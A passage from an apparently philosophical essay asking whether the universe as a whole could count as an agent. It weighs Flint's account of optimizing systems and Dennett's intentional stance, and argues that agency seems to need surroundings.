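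The need for something outside the system is clearer when we consider energy. Flint concedes that a sealed chamber eventually uses up its power source and decays into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking there are no optimizing systems. He suggests two fixes. One is to assume that something outside the system supplies it with power, which means every optimizing system has surroundings. The other, which doesn't imply surroundings, is to require only that the system head for its target up to some chosen time.

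The same review argues that optimization isn't enough for agency, because an agent must also learn. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. This would bring back Biehl's condition or something close to it, because if the same agent could be in many different universes, each universe must contain more than the agent.

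### The interpreter as the outside

Whether something is an agent may also depend on how well we can predict it by treating it as one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, called this method the *intentional stance*. We assume the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves its desires in light of its beliefs. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really does have beliefs.

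The stance works well for people and chess computers, and Dennett also applies it to clams, thermostats and even lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes Dennett as saying that the patterns we describe in terms of belief and desire persist by "absorbing physical perturbations". This is close to Flint's idea of a target that a system reaches despite disturbances.

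A universe could be an agent in Dennett's sense only if someone could predict it from the intentional stance, so the interpreter might seem to serve as the outside that a universe otherwise lacks. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarizes his view as saying that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but how well the stance works for a given observer is an objective fact.

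But the interpreter doesn't have to be outside the system, or even exist. Bacteria behaved just as predictably before anyone existed to predict them. Goff is part of the universe, and he adopts something like the intentional stance towards it when he infers from the value of life that the universe would have chosen to allow life. And if someone outside a simulated universe watches it on a screen, this doesn't give the simulated universe an environment, because the viewer has no effect on it.

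It is doubtful that Dennett's intentional stance works for our universe. Dennett requires the stance to yield many reliable predictions. Goff's hypothesis accounts for a few numbers that physicists had already measured, but we still have to use the laws of physics to predict what the universe will do next.

Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs also favour agents with surroundings. His main rule is to attribute to a system the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. People know about the things they have encountered, so we need to know where they have been. The universe as a whole has no location and has encountered nothing else. We could correctly predict the rebuilt self-balancing system by saying that it believes it has too few variables at 1 and wants more. But if we ask how it came to have that belief, the rule directs us to the controller, the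 part that responds to the other variables. This gives the reply by division some independent support, because the rule picks out the controller without assuming that agents need an outside. The support is limited, since the rule comes from practice with people and animals, all of which have surroundings.
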